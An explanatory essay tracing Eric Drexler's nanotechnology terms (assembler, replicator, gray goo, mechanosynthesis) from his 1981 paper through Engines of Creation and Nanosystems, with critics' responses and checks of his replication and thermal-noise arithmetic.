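# Eric Drexler's original vocabulary of nanotechnology: assemblers, replicators and molecular manufacturing, 1981 to the 1990s

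## The 1981 paper: an argument from living cells

In the 1980s, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler used the word "nanotechnology" to mean building things to exact atomic specifications with molecule-sized machines. Nobody has yet built such a manufacturing system. Drexler first argued for it in a short 1981 journal article, which relied almost entirely on a comparison with living cells. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) later supplied most of the vocabulary, including "assembler" and "replicator", and his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) supplied the physics.

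A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, compares it to the width of ten hydrogen atoms, or about 1/80,000 of the width of a human hair. Cells are full of working parts between a few nanometres and a few tens of nanometres across. Many of them are proteins, which are chains of amino acids folded into a particular shape. An enzyme is a protein that holds other molecules so that a certain reaction goes much faster than it would in open solution. A ribosome is a larger assembly of proteins and RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) that works rather like a small factory running on stored instructions. It reads a copy of a gene and joins amino acids one at a time in the order the gene specifies.

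### Feynman and Taniguchi

Histories of nanotechnology usually start with the physicist Richard Feynman's *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), the transcript of a talk he gave at Caltech in December 1959. Feynman proposed making machines smaller in stages. An operator would control mechanical hands at a quarter of normal scale and use them to make tools and hands at one-sixteenth, and so on, with ten times as many hands at each stage. This would eventually produce "a billion tiny factories" drilling and stamping parts in parallel. They would need little material, because volume falls with the cube of length. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale need less than two percent of the material in one full-sized lathe.

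Feynman didn't ask about arranging single atoms until late in the talk, and then he claimed only that no law of physics prevented it. He even guessed that chemists would be able to synthesize anything by the time his devices worked, so chemistry would have no use for them.

The word "nanotechnology" came from production engineering. Norio Taniguchi of Tokyo Science University introduced it, as "nano-technology", at a conference in 1974. Ordinary precision finishing worked to about a micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre, and Taniguchi wanted a name for finishing to one nanometre. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its entry *nanotechnology*. His own research was on machining hard, brittle materials such as quartz and silicon, so the word first meant very fine machining. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, quotes another line from Taniguchi's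 paper, about processing materials "by one atom or one molecule". That line does extend to atoms, but as a limit on how finely one can shape a material, and it does not refer to molecular machines.

Drexler seems to have started without either of them. The anthropologist Chris Toumey asked him about the Feynman talk, and reports in *Apostolic Succession* (2005) that Drexler came across a mention of it in *Physics Today* while looking for references for the 1981 article. Toumey found only seven citations of the talk in scientific journals from the 1960s and 1970s. In a longer study, *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (2008), he considers a comparison between Feynman and Gregor Mendel, who worked out the principles of genetics first but had no influence on the people who later rediscovered them.

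### Designing proteins

Drexler's *Molecular engineering* (1981) is a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Drexler, then at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory, opened with Feynman but took the opposite approach, building up from molecules. He pointed out that chip making handles atoms in bulk, and that the graininess of matter causes defects as devices shrink. Cells already build from molecules, using tools that are exact to the atom, and Drexler planned to borrow those tools. Engineers would learn to design new proteins, build machines out of them, and then use the protein machines to build tougher machines containing no protein.

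Drexler openly argued from close analogies with nature and existing technology instead of offering a mathematical proof. He thought this approach was respectable because nobody needs a proof, or even a finished drawing, to accept that someone could make a clock out of zirconium.

Drexler's most original argument in the article is that designing a protein is a different problem from predicting how a natural one folds, and an easier one. Protein design looked like the hard part because chemists in 1981 could not predict a natural protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, which raised the question of how they could design one.

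Evolution tends to leave natural proteins only just stable enough to work, which makes their shapes hard to calculate. If a protein folds very firmly, a random mutation is unlikely to make the fold firmer or easier to predict, but natural selection ignores the change as long as the protein still folds and lasts long enough to do its job. Damage builds up until the protein is close to failing, and selection then starts to remove further changes. An engineer can design proteins with a wider margin of stability. She can choose a sequence with features that favour one fold, such as well-placed electric charges, extra cross-links and water-avoiding groups that pack into the core, and she can reject any candidate that looks hard to predict.

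Drexler added a calculation. Proteins use 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 1,000 has 20¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or roughly 10¹³⁰⁰. Suppose that only one sequence in 10⁷⁰⁰ folds predictably. That still leaves

10¹³⁰⁰ ÷ 10⁷⁰⁰ = 10⁶⁰⁰

usable sequences. This is a good reason to think that suitable proteins exist. It is no help in finding one, since at odds of one in 10⁷⁰⁰ blind trial would never succeed, and Drexler chose the fraction for its pessimism; nobody had measured it. The real weight falls on the design rules, together with his remark that even a low success rate leads to a growing stock of designs that work.

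### From proteins to machines

Could anyone build a machine out of such proteins? Drexler replied with a list that pairs ordinary machine parts with molecules that do a similar job. A selection from it:

| Machine part | Job | Molecular counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Struts, casings | Transmit force, hold positions | Microtubules, cellulose |
| Cables | Transmit tension | Collagen |
| Actuators | Move things | Actin and myosin (the proteins of muscle) |
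| Motors | Turn shafts | The motor that spins a bacterium's tail |
| Bearings | Support moving parts | Sigma bonds |
| Clamps | Hold workpieces | Binding sites of enzymes |
| Tools | Modify workpieces | Metal complexes, reactive groups |
| Production lines | Construct devices | Enzyme systems, ribosomes |
| Numerical control | Store and read programs | The genetic system |

A sigma bond is the ordinary single bond between two atoms. The groups on either side can rotate around it, and Drexler estimated that it could support a force of about a billionth of a newton. Some of the pairings are looser than others, and he marked one, the conveyor belt, as only a partial match. More importantly, the list has no row for the part the plan needs most, an arm that can hold different tools and put them where an operator wants them. Drexler inferred it from the rest, writing that feasible machines "presumably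 include manipulators able to wield a variety of tools".

Drexler gave reasons to think such an arm could work. Heat keeps every molecule vibrating, but in typical structures the movement is a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, so a tool could still reach the right atom. For control, fine wires could carry electric signals that make a protein change shape, and molecular sensors could provide feedback.

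The arm would change how chemistry is done. In a flask, molecules drift until they happen to collide in the right position with enough energy. To alter one bond in a large molecule full of similar bonds, a chemist has to find a way to single it out, whereas a machine could select the bond by its location. Protein machines would still need water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler wanted them to build a second generation of machines from compact structures with strong bonds in all three dimensions, an early form of the diamond-like "diamondoid" machinery in *Nanosystems*. These machines could run at low pressure and extreme temperatures, and could use highly reactive fragments of molecules. Drexler wrote that one might "speculate" that they could make most structures of technological interest.

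Drexler was not very worried about errors in assembly. Some cells copy DNA with only about one mistake per 10¹¹ units by checking the copy. The final error rate is roughly the initial error rate times the fraction of errors the check misses. If a machine misplaces one part in 10,000 and its inspection misses one fault in 10,000, about one part in 100 million ends up wrong, and engineers know how to design systems that tolerate that.

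Drexler also addressed an objection that biologists were likely to raise, that organisms would already have such machines if they were possible and useful. By that logic, he answered, bone must be a better structural material than graphite composite, nerves must be faster than wires, and the wheel must be useless. Evolution produces only what it can reach in small steps, so a machine's absence from nature is little evidence that it wouldn't work. I think this answers the objection, but it supports the proposal less than it may seem to. People had already built composites, wires and wheels by 1981, but they had not built the machines Drexler proposed.

 

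### The words in the article

Drexler called his subject "molecular engineering", the devices "molecular machinery", the field as a whole "molecular technology", and chip making "microtechnology". The paper does not use the words "nanotechnology", "assembler" or "replicator". The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing later put the text online as "the first journal article on molecular nanotechnology", which describes the idea fairly but uses a term Drexler had not yet used.

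Self-copying machines are nearly absent too. The idea appears in a parenthesis, in a passage on the cost of molecular computers. Drexler wrote that molecular production could run without human labor, so labor costs, including those for "production of additional production equipment", would approach zero. That phrase implies a factory that makes more factories, but he did not describe a machine that copies itself. He also did not discuss one getting out of control, beyond a general mention of "opportunities and dangers".

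Drexler said more about uses. A cube 0.1 micrometres on a side, containing some 10⁸ atoms, could probably store a bit or perform a logic operation, giving 10¹⁵ elements per cubic centimetre. He also proposed repairing frozen tissue, an idea that mattered a great deal to some of his readers in the 1990s.

The words missing from the 1981 paper appeared over the next five years. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, Drexler was lecturing widely on "replicating assemblers" by 1985. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* dates the name "assembler" to 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* was published, so Drexler probably used the word in talks a little before it appeared in the book.

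### How far the analogy reaches

The physicist Richard Jones, a persistent and fairly sympathetic critic of Drexler, accepts the starting point. In *Right and wrong lessons from biology* (2006), an essay on his weblog Soft Machines, he calls cell biology a compelling existence proof that complex machines can work at the nanoscale. People disagree about what else follows. An engineer may see cells as the product of random design and poor materials and expect to do far better, while a biologist may see billions of years of optimization and expect to do no better at all. Jones thinks the truth is somewhere in between, and he grants the engineers at least one good example, which is that cells make little use of electric conduction over more than a few nanometres.

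Jones's main complaint is about the physics. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, he points out that water molecules constantly batter anything of this size, that parts bend and flex at random, and that surfaces stick together. Cells exploit all of this. Their parts find each other by drifting and sticking, and their motors work by changing shape. The list of machine parts is therefore less reassuring than it looks. A muscle protein and a solenoid both move things, but that doesn't mean one can replace the other in a mechanical design. Jones thinks supporters of rigid molecular machines underestimate the difficulties, though he doesn't think such machines break any physical law.

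The argument also has a gap unrelated to rigidity. The ribosome is the article's best precedent because it takes instructions, but it makes only chains of amino acids. The instructions can vary the order of the amino acids, but the chemistry hardly changes. Enzymes as a group carry out a much wider range of reactions, but each one is specialized. Cells therefore show that special-purpose molecular machines are possible, including one that follows a program, but a general-purpose builder remains an extrapolation from them.

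Drexler tried to close the gap by shifting the burden of proof to sceptics. He wrote that a sceptic must apparently maintain that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build the next generation. He found each position hard to defend. But a sceptic could reject all three and still say that nobody knows yet whether parts that work well in their own settings would work together as a programmable arm, or how many structures such an arm could make.

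### What protein design has confirmed

Drexler revisited his predictions in 1988, in a short review that now accompanies the article. By then chemists had designed a small protein from scratch, a bundle of four helices called alpha-4. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size. The problem of predicting how natural proteins fold was still unsolved. Drexler thought this was what his argument had implied, that designers could succeed before the prediction problem was solved and could make proteins more stable than natural selection had required.

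The result was weaker than it looked, because a protein can be highly stable without having the definite shape a machine part needs. Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026) note in *Protein engineering*, a long status report on the field, that the four-helix designs of the late 1980s typically formed "molten globules", compact structures that shifted between arrangements.

Alpha-4 did not come out of Drexler's proposal either. William DeGrado, one of its designers, told Toumey that he learned of the 1981 article only after starting his own work on design. That arguably makes alpha-4 better evidence, since it came from someone with no stake in the prediction. But another protein designer, Carl Pabo, credited the article as a key source of his motivation and followed its suggestions in some detail in a 1983 paper in *Nature*.

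The firmer confirmation came in 2003, when the biochemist David Baker and his colleagues designed Top7, a protein with a new kind of fold containing both helices and strands. AlphaFold2, the AI program that transformed protein structure prediction, appeared only in 2021, so design was ahead of prediction by nearly two decades.

Since then the two have merged. In a common workflow that Ai and colleagues describe, one AI program (RFdiffusion) generates a backbone, a second (ProteinMPNN) finds a sequence to fit it, and AlphaFold predicts whether the sequence will fold as intended. Protein design, which looked like the most doubtful part of the plan in 1981, now works. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, a 2025 review, gives the example of small proteins designed this way to neutralize snake venom toxins. They stay folded above 95 °C, and all of the envenomed mice in the experiment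 survived.

Protein machines are at a much earlier stage. Researchers have designed enzymes for reactions unknown in nature, and axle-and-rotor assemblies that can sit in several rotational positions. They have also built walkers. The Tumbleweed has three legs that bind to a DNA track, and it steps when the experimenters add chemical signals in sequence. The Lawnmower is a ball covered in protein-cutting enzymes that moves over a "lawn" of short protein chains at up to 80 nanometres a second. It cuts the chains as it goes, so it tends to drift towards uncut ones. Both walkers work by biasing random thermal motion, which is much closer to Jones's picture of nanoscale engineering than to gears and shafts.

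Walkers designed from scratch still wander at random along their tracks. *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track*, a paper from 2026, describes the unsolved challenge as getting flexible parts to bind a surface, move in one direction and convert energy in a coordinated way. A manipulator that picks up tools and places reactive groups on command would have to do considerably more.

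Nobody appears to have built the second generation, in which protein machines would make tougher machines from another material. Chemists have made some progress on machine-guided synthesis by a different route. *A Molecular Machine Directs the Synthesis of a Rotaxane* (2025) describes an artificial machine that helps to make a rotaxane, a molecule in which a ring sits on an axle with bulky stoppers at both ends. Like an enzyme, the machine guides the synthesis of one kind of product.

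## Engines of Creation: definitions and rough estimates

Drexler's 1981 article named few of the ideas in its argument. In *Engines of Creation*, he rewrote the argument for general readers and supplied the missing terms. He first divided technology into two kinds. Bulk technology, from chipped flint to silicon chips, handles atoms in large groups, and even a transistor in a 1986 microchip contained trillions of them. Molecular technology would control atoms and molecules individually. Because the parts of microcircuits were measured in micrometres and molecules are measured in nanometres, Drexler told readers they could use "nanotechnology" as another word for molecular technology.

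Nanotechnology therefore took its name from size, although its definition depended on control over individual atoms. Hardly anyone would have noticed the difference in 1986, but a powder of nanometre-sized grains fits the name and not the definition, because its maker handles the atoms in bulk. A discussion group called the MIT Nanotechnology Study Group compiled the book's glossary, which also defined nanotechnology by control, as building to complex atomic specifications by manipulating individual atoms and molecules.

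### Assemblers and their relatives

Drexler applied the central word, "assembler", to the second generation of machines in his 1981 plan, which protein machines would build and which would be tougher than them. Like a ribosome, an assembler would follow a program, but it could use almost any reactive molecule known to chemists and bond it anywhere on a workpiece, adding a few atoms at a time. The Study Group compared it to a computer-driven machine shop.

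Drexler was much more confident than in 1981. He now wrote that "assemblers definitely are feasible", although he based this on much the same comparison between molecules and machine parts. He also answered some new objections. Quantum uncertainty blurs electrons far more than whole atoms, whose heavy nuclei keep them fairly well in place. Radiation damages molecular machines, but cells survive it by repairing and replacing parts. These answers are reasonable, but none provides a new calculation about an assembler or fills the gap left by the 1981 article.

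Critics and admirers often write of a "universal assembler". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the phrase to a section heading in *Engines of Creation* and finds it in neither the book's running text nor *Nanosystems*. Under the heading, Drexler claimed that assemblers could build "almost anything" that natural law allows. In the notes he added that they "will not be able to build everything that could exist". His example was a structure that, like a stone arch, would collapse unless all its pieces were in place, and that might leave no room for scaffolding.

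That exception is small, and it concerns the order in which pieces go together, not whether a suitable chemical reaction exists for each step. Drexler was less careful in chapter 3, where he called assemblers a general fabrication system "able to make anything that can be designed". Readers who took assemblers to be universal machines were exaggerating, but his wording was partly responsible.

A "disassembler" would do the reverse, taking an object apart a few atoms at a time and recording its structure. Drexler argued that enzymes, acids and other chemicals can already break bonds, and that nothing is absolutely immune to corrosion. This argument supports disassembly better than it supports recording, since acid can dissolve an object without recording its structure. Drexler did not explain how the machine would identify each group of atoms it removed.

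"Nanocomputers" would direct both kinds of machine. Drexler based his estimates on a mechanical computer, with sliding rods in place of electric currents, because the quantum behaviour of electrons in tiny circuits was hard to predict. He thought a simple one would fit in a hundredth of a cubic micrometre. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times more slowly than electrical ones, but they would have only a millionth as far to go, so the machine could still be faster than the computers of 1986. A nanocomputer could direct disassemblers to record an object and then assemblers to build copies of it.

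### Replicators

"Replicator" is the broadest word in the book and the only major one that Drexler borrowed. The zoologist Richard Dawkins had used it for things that give rise to copies of themselves, and Drexler introduced it with an experiment on evolution in a test tube. Biochemists put RNA molecules in a solution with RNA subunits and a copying protein from a virus. The protein copies the RNA, sometimes with mistakes, and the strands that get copied fastest take over. The experimenters end up with much the same strand, about 220 subunits long, whatever RNA they start with.

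RNA copied in a test tube is a replicator even though it builds nothing, because a replicator only has to be copied. Ideas can also be replicators when people pass them on; Dawkins called these "memes". Ribosomes, which Drexler called "primitive assemblers", build proteins but don't copy themselves.

The Study Group's glossary gives two senses of "replicator." In the stricter sense, used in discussions of evolution, a replicator passes on any changes it has undergone. In the broader sense, it only has to make a copy of itself. A rabbit's genes are replicators in both senses, but the rabbit is one only in the broader sense, because its young do not inherit a notch in its ear. The difference matters for safety, since a machine that copies a fixed design without inheriting errors would multiply without evolving.

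In chapter 4, Drexler wrote that, with correct design, the difference between an assembler system and a replicator would "lie entirely in the assembler's programming". He also said there that assemblers would not replicate by themselves. They would need a tape of instructions, something to read it, and machinery to process fuel and raw materials. Only a system that already had all of this could switch between copying itself and making something else by changing the tape. Many later writers lost this distinction between an assembler and an assembler system. MIT Technology Review, for instance, explained "assemblers" as self-replicating nanorobots.

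Drexler's best-known illustration is a rocket engine grown in a vat. The operator fills the vat with a milky fluid of replicating assemblers, which workers have raised in another vat and then reprogrammed by spreading a new tape among them, "a bit like infecting bacteria with a virus". The assemblers attach to a seed that contains the plans, and then to one another, until they form a scaffold in the shape of the engine. A clear fluid brings raw materials, and the assemblers build the engine from diamond fibres and sapphire in less than a day. The finished engine has less than a tenth of the mass of a metal one.

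He also considered a flat sheet of assembler arms, each covering its own small patch and placing a million atoms a second. The sheet would add about a hundred layers of atoms per second, or the thickness of a sheet of paper in an hour, so a slab a metre thick would take more than a year. Faster arms would produce too much heat. One of his solutions was to make many small blocks at once and have larger machines put them together, which is close to the factory design he later preferred.

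### The replication estimate

In Drexler's plan, building large objects quickly required assemblers by the ton, so the assemblers had to copy themselves. He estimated how fast they could do this from their size and working speed.

He started with an assembler arm and its box, containing a million atoms. Several more arms would add about a million each, and the tape readers and chemical processors might be equally complicated. A simple mechanical computer would add roughly 100 million. The total came to less than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to leave a margin. For speed, he assumed that the system places a million atoms per second. Then

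1,000,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds,

or nearly 17 minutes per copy, about as fast as a bacterium under good conditions.

Ten hours is 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. Because the copies also make copies, the number of replicators doubles in each period and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. If only the first machine made copies, there would be 36 new ones. Drexler went on to compare the growing mass with the Earth and the Sun. Readers can check those figures from the mass of one replicator, which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms if its atoms weigh about as much as carbon on average.

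| Mass to exceed | Doublings needed | Time at 1,000 seconds each | Drexler's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ton | about 65 | 18 hours | less than a day |
| The Earth | about 138 | 38 hours | less than two days |
| The Sun and planets | about 156 | 43 hours | another four hours |

The arithmetic is correct except for one small error. The Sun and planets together have about 333,000 times the mass of the Earth, which takes a little over 18 more doublings, or five hours instead of four. The replicators would still outweigh them all within two days of the start. Drexler added that the bottle of chemicals would have run out long before then, so the last two rows illustrate exponential growth and are not forecasts.

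Drexler assumed the arm's size, because he had no design for it in 1986. The arm he published in 1992 had four million atoms, not counting its base, power supply or controls. His first guess was therefore low, but rounding up to a billion easily covers the difference.

Drexler based his estimate of assembler speed on enzymes, the fastest of which, such as carbonic anhydrase, process almost a million molecules per second. He supported it by arguing that shorter limbs can swing back and forth more often, which is why a mosquito beats its wings far faster than a person can flap an arm. An assembler arm would be about 50 million times shorter than a human one, so a million movements per second would be as slow for it as one movement a minute is for a person's arm.

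The comparison with carbonic anhydrase favors the assembler, though, because the enzyme repeats one simple reaction between carbon dioxide and water. An assembler would have to read an instruction, fetch the right piece, perhaps change tools, and put the piece in a particular place. A ribosome does something more like that, and in bacteria it adds only about 20 amino acids, or 300 atoms, a second. At that rate a single arm would need more than a month to place a billion atoms. Bacteria reproduce quickly because each has tens of thousands of ribosomes working in parallel.

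A stiff machine might well be much faster than a ribosome, but nobody had shown this in 1986. Speed affects the conclusion less than one might expect. A replicator a hundred times slower than Drexler's would still produce a ton of copies in about eleven weeks if it kept finding materials and energy.

### Gray goo

In chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", Drexler considered replicators that could find their materials outdoors. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time might crowd out real ones. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might spread on the wind like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He reported that people familiar with nanotechnology called this "the gray goo problem". The replicators need not be gray or gooey, but the name was meant to convey that a replicator able to wipe out life might be superior in an evolutionary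 sense and still be less interesting than crabgrass. "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers," he concluded, and he thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to cause such a disaster.

The replication estimate does not show that such a machine is possible. The replicator in chapter 4 floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals, whereas one in the wild would have to find its food, break down wood, leaves and flesh, extract the elements it needed and survive the weather. In the same chapter, Drexler noted that a replicator would be easier to build and control if it depended on prefabricated parts, as a rabbit depends on vitamins in its diet.

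Drexler opened chapter 11 by describing replicating assemblers and thinking machines as basic threats to people and to life on Earth. He argued that existing organisms are far from the limits of what is possible and that machines improve faster than organisms do, so both kinds of machine may overtake them. He also feared that a government with replicators to produce its goods and weapons, and advanced AI to do its skilled work, would no longer depend on its people. A good part of the chapter is about such deliberate uses of power, although most readers remembered the risk of an accident with replicators.

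Two more of the book's terms come from Drexler's safety proposals. A "limited assembler" has built-in restrictions, for example so that it can make only one product. A "sealed assembler laboratory" is a tiny enclosed workspace that lets information in and out but keeps assemblers and their products inside. Drexler suggested running signals through the walls along extremely fine wires, so that any attempt to replace a segment would show up as a change in resistance. If someone tampered with the laboratory, it would destroy its contents. In the notes, he admitted that researchers might use a sealed laboratory to design machines that others could then build without one, and that hiding the designs would be "at best" a stopgap.

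### Limits on runaway replication

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas made what he described as a first quantitative study of the danger of ecophagy, or "eating the environment". Using assumptions that favored rapid replication, he considered a machine of about 70 million atoms that could copy itself in 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's. He found that such replicators could in theory consume the living world in about three hours.

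He then considered what could slow it down. Replicators drifting at 10 metres a second from a single place would take about 23 days to reach the far side of the Earth, but someone could release them in many places at once. Shortages of particular elements would also cause delays. The machine designs of the time needed so much more sulfur than living things contain that copying might take up to 41 times as long. A better choice of materials could reduce this delay.

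Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product would release about 100 million joules. Half of the growth takes place in the last doubling. If that doubling took only 100 seconds, it would release heat thousands of times faster than the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and the replicators would burn their own food. To keep the warming to about 4 °C, they would have to spread the process over about 20 months. Growth would therefore stop being exponential quite early, giving people time to notice. Faster replicators would be hotter and easier to detect.

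These limits on speed help only if somebody is watching and has a defence ready. In one of Freitas's cases, "gray dust" would float in the air, taking carbon from carbon dioxide and energy from sunlight. It could block the Sun within two days of release, and if people first noticed when one percent of the light had gone, they would have about three and a half hours left. He thought sensitive dust monitors could raise the alarm much earlier. He also considered it highly unlikely that anyone would create such replicators by accident, because they would be very difficult to design.

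Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* gives a simpler reply. It argues that nobody knows how to build an assembler, and that in any case assemblers could not travel far on their own and would run out of raw material. The first point is correct and is a good reason not to worry about gray goo now. The second is weaker, because wind can carry small particles around the world and the raw material in Drexler's scenario is all living things.

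### The 2004 revision

Drexler eventually gave up the free-floating replicator. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper, *Safe exponential manufacturing*. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) reprints the abstract and explains that the early focus on self-replication came from the biological model in the 1981 article. Phoenix and Drexler proposed fixing the tiny machines in place inside a factory that would assemble small parts into larger ones. The factory would not need to be able to move about, live off natural resources or mutate. An arm removed from it would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Since manufacturers would gain nothing from free-living replicators, they thought governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous one.

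Drexler and Phoenix kept the idea of exponential growth, as the title of their paper makes clear. Production can still double repeatedly if a factory can make the parts of another factory. By the broad definition in the 1986 glossary, such a factory is a replicator too, and in chapter 4 Drexler had described a network of automated factories as "self-replicating". In 2004 he dropped the idea that each microscopic machine should carry everything it needs to copy itself. This makes an accident much less likely, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately building a runaway replicator, which Drexler still considered physically possible. Phoenix, in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), said that it could only come from "a deliberate and difficult engineering process". Both men were more worried about people using factories to make ordinary, non-replicating weapons in huge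 numbers.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the gray goo scenario an "obsolete distraction". He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks, but he regretted the catchy name. He suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He also wished he had started earlier to describe a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet. According to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, gray goo kept many scientists from taking his proposal seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for a danger they considered impossible.

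### "Ten to fifty years"

In chapter 1, Drexler predicted that these developments would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036 counting from publication. He gave general reasons to expect fast progress but did not calculate the dates. He argued that each step would bring immediate rewards, companies and armed forces would compete, and computer-aided design would speed up the work.

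Drexler's arguments for feasibility could not establish a date either. In chapter 3, he defended long-range engineering forecasts with the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who understood levers and gears well enough to design sound machines that nobody could yet make, although he lacked the aerodynamics to design a working aircraft. But good ball bearings came into use some three hundred years after Leonardo proposed them, so an engineer could be right about a design without knowing when it would be built.

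The early end of the range was wrong, since no one had built an assembler by the end of 1996. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition, Drexler (2006) described considerable progress on the tools. Computing power had grown 10,000-fold, designing and making a new protein took weeks, and researchers could design and make a DNA structure of a million atoms in one working day. Molecular manufacturing had still not been achieved, and this time he set no date, writing only that such abilities might arrive sooner than most people would expect.

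Forty of the fifty years have passed. AI has made protein design much faster, which fits Drexler's expectation that better design tools would speed up progress, so the last ten years may not follow the pace of the first forty. But no one has yet built the programmable arm, and assemblers would also have to move from the laboratory into general use to "sweep the world" by 2036.

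## Nanosystems: physical calculations and the dispute over them

Drexler worked out the physics in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the textbook based on it, *Nanosystems*. MIT's Department of Architecture granted the degree, and his adviser was the AI researcher Marvin Minsky.

Drexler's vocabulary changed too. The table of contents of *Nanosystems* lists "mechanosynthesis", "molecular manufacturing systems", "molecular mills" and "molecular manipulators". It does not include "assembler", "replicator" or "nanotechnology", and its closest reference to self-copying is a subsection headed "Manufacture of manufacturing systems".

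Jacob Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024) quotes the main definitions. Mechanosynthesis is mechanically guided chemical synthesis. Molecular manufacturing is the construction of objects to complex atomic specifications, through sequences of reactions directed by non-biological molecular machinery. That definition excludes the ribosome, Drexler's original model for an assembler, and doesn't require anything to copy itself. The text keeps the word "nanotechnology" in "molecular nanotechnology", the name for the whole field.

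"Assembler" is no longer a central term in *Nanosystems*. The smallest complete machine in the book is a "minimal diamondoid-material mechanosynthetic system". Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle call this machine a minimal assembler in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler still used the word in *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book he co-wrote in 1991, which describes a "general-purpose assembler" resembling a factory robot. He seems to have chosen the new terms for a technical audience.

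### Why the machines have to be stiff

Heat makes every molecule vibrate, so a tool can miss its target. In 1981 Drexler had said only that the movement was small compared with the distance between atoms. In *Nanosystems* he gave the problem a whole chapter.

Treat the tip of the tool as a weight on a spring. The typical size of its jitter is the square root of kT divided by the stiffness of the spring, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature (300 K), kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre,

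√(4.1 × 10⁻²¹ ÷ 10) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.02 nanometres.

That is about an eighth of the length of an ordinary bond between carbon atoms. Errors come from the rare larger swings, though. Suppose that the tool reacts with the wrong atom if it strays by 0.125 nanometres, a little less than the length of a carbon-carbon double bond. Stretching the spring that far takes half the stiffness times the distance squared, or 7.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is about 19 times kT. The Boltzmann factor, which compares the chance of finding the tip there with the chance of finding it on target, is then

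e⁻¹⁹ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹.

Doubling the stiffness doubles the exponent and cuts the factor to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a designer gains a lot from a modest increase in stiffness. The factor isn't quite an error rate, since a misplaced molecule may still fail to react.

A tool's stiffness depends on its shape and material. The stiffness of a rod fixed at one end rises with the fourth power of its thickness and falls with the cube of its length. A solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 30 thick would have a stiffness of about 120 newtons per metre, but one half as thick would have only about 7. Proteins are typically a few hundred times less stiff than diamond, so a protein rod of the larger size would jitter by about 0.1 nanometres, nearly enough to count as a miss. This is why Drexler proposed short, thick arms and preferred diamondoid. Cooling a tool to 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, would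 cut the stiffness it needs to about a quarter for the same chance of a miss.

### The arm, the minimal system and the factory

The manipulator arm in *Nanosystems* has four million atoms and is 100 nanometres long and 30 thick. Freitas and Merkle counted 49 parts in the design, excluding the base. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler calculated that the arm, working in a vacuum at room temperature, might attach a molecule to the wrong end of a carbon-carbon double bond only once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

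*Unbounding the Future* used a more cautious rate of one error in 10¹² and said that large products might have "just a few atoms out of place". That is true only as a proportion. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a machine that placed them one at a time would misplace 50 billion even at the lower rate of one error in 10¹⁵, and large products would have to tolerate faults.

The minimal system is a box about 100 nanometres on each side, with some 20 million atoms and 100 moving parts. It floats in a liquid full of prepared molecules, each with a "handle" at one end. Receptors in the wall grip the handles and turn to carry the molecules into a helium-filled interior. A manipulator inside converts the molecules into highly reactive fragments, presses the fragments against the workpiece and sends the used handles to a waste pump.

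The system could perform about 200 operations a second, or about 17 million a day, enough to build something as complex as itself. Drexler allowed one error in 10⁸ operations, so roughly one product in six would contain a fault. Freitas and Merkle noticed that he had also omitted something more basic, a method for separating a finished copy from its parent without disturbing the parent's interior.

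Operators would control the machine, which has no onboard computer, by changing the pressure of the surrounding liquid. Each mechanism would respond at its own threshold, and one version has 20 thresholds, 10 atmospheres apart. The scheme is clumsy because raising the pressure to a higher threshold also sets off the mechanisms with lower ones. But one series of pressure pulses can drive any number of identical machines.

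Replicators can follow broadcast instructions instead of carrying their own computers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that Merkle, who developed the idea further, called such machines "gutless wonders". Drexler had estimated in 1986 that the onboard computer accounted for most of a replicator's atoms, so leaving it out made the machine much smaller. It also made an accident less likely, since the machines stop when the broadcast stops, although someone who wanted a runaway replicator could still put the computer back.

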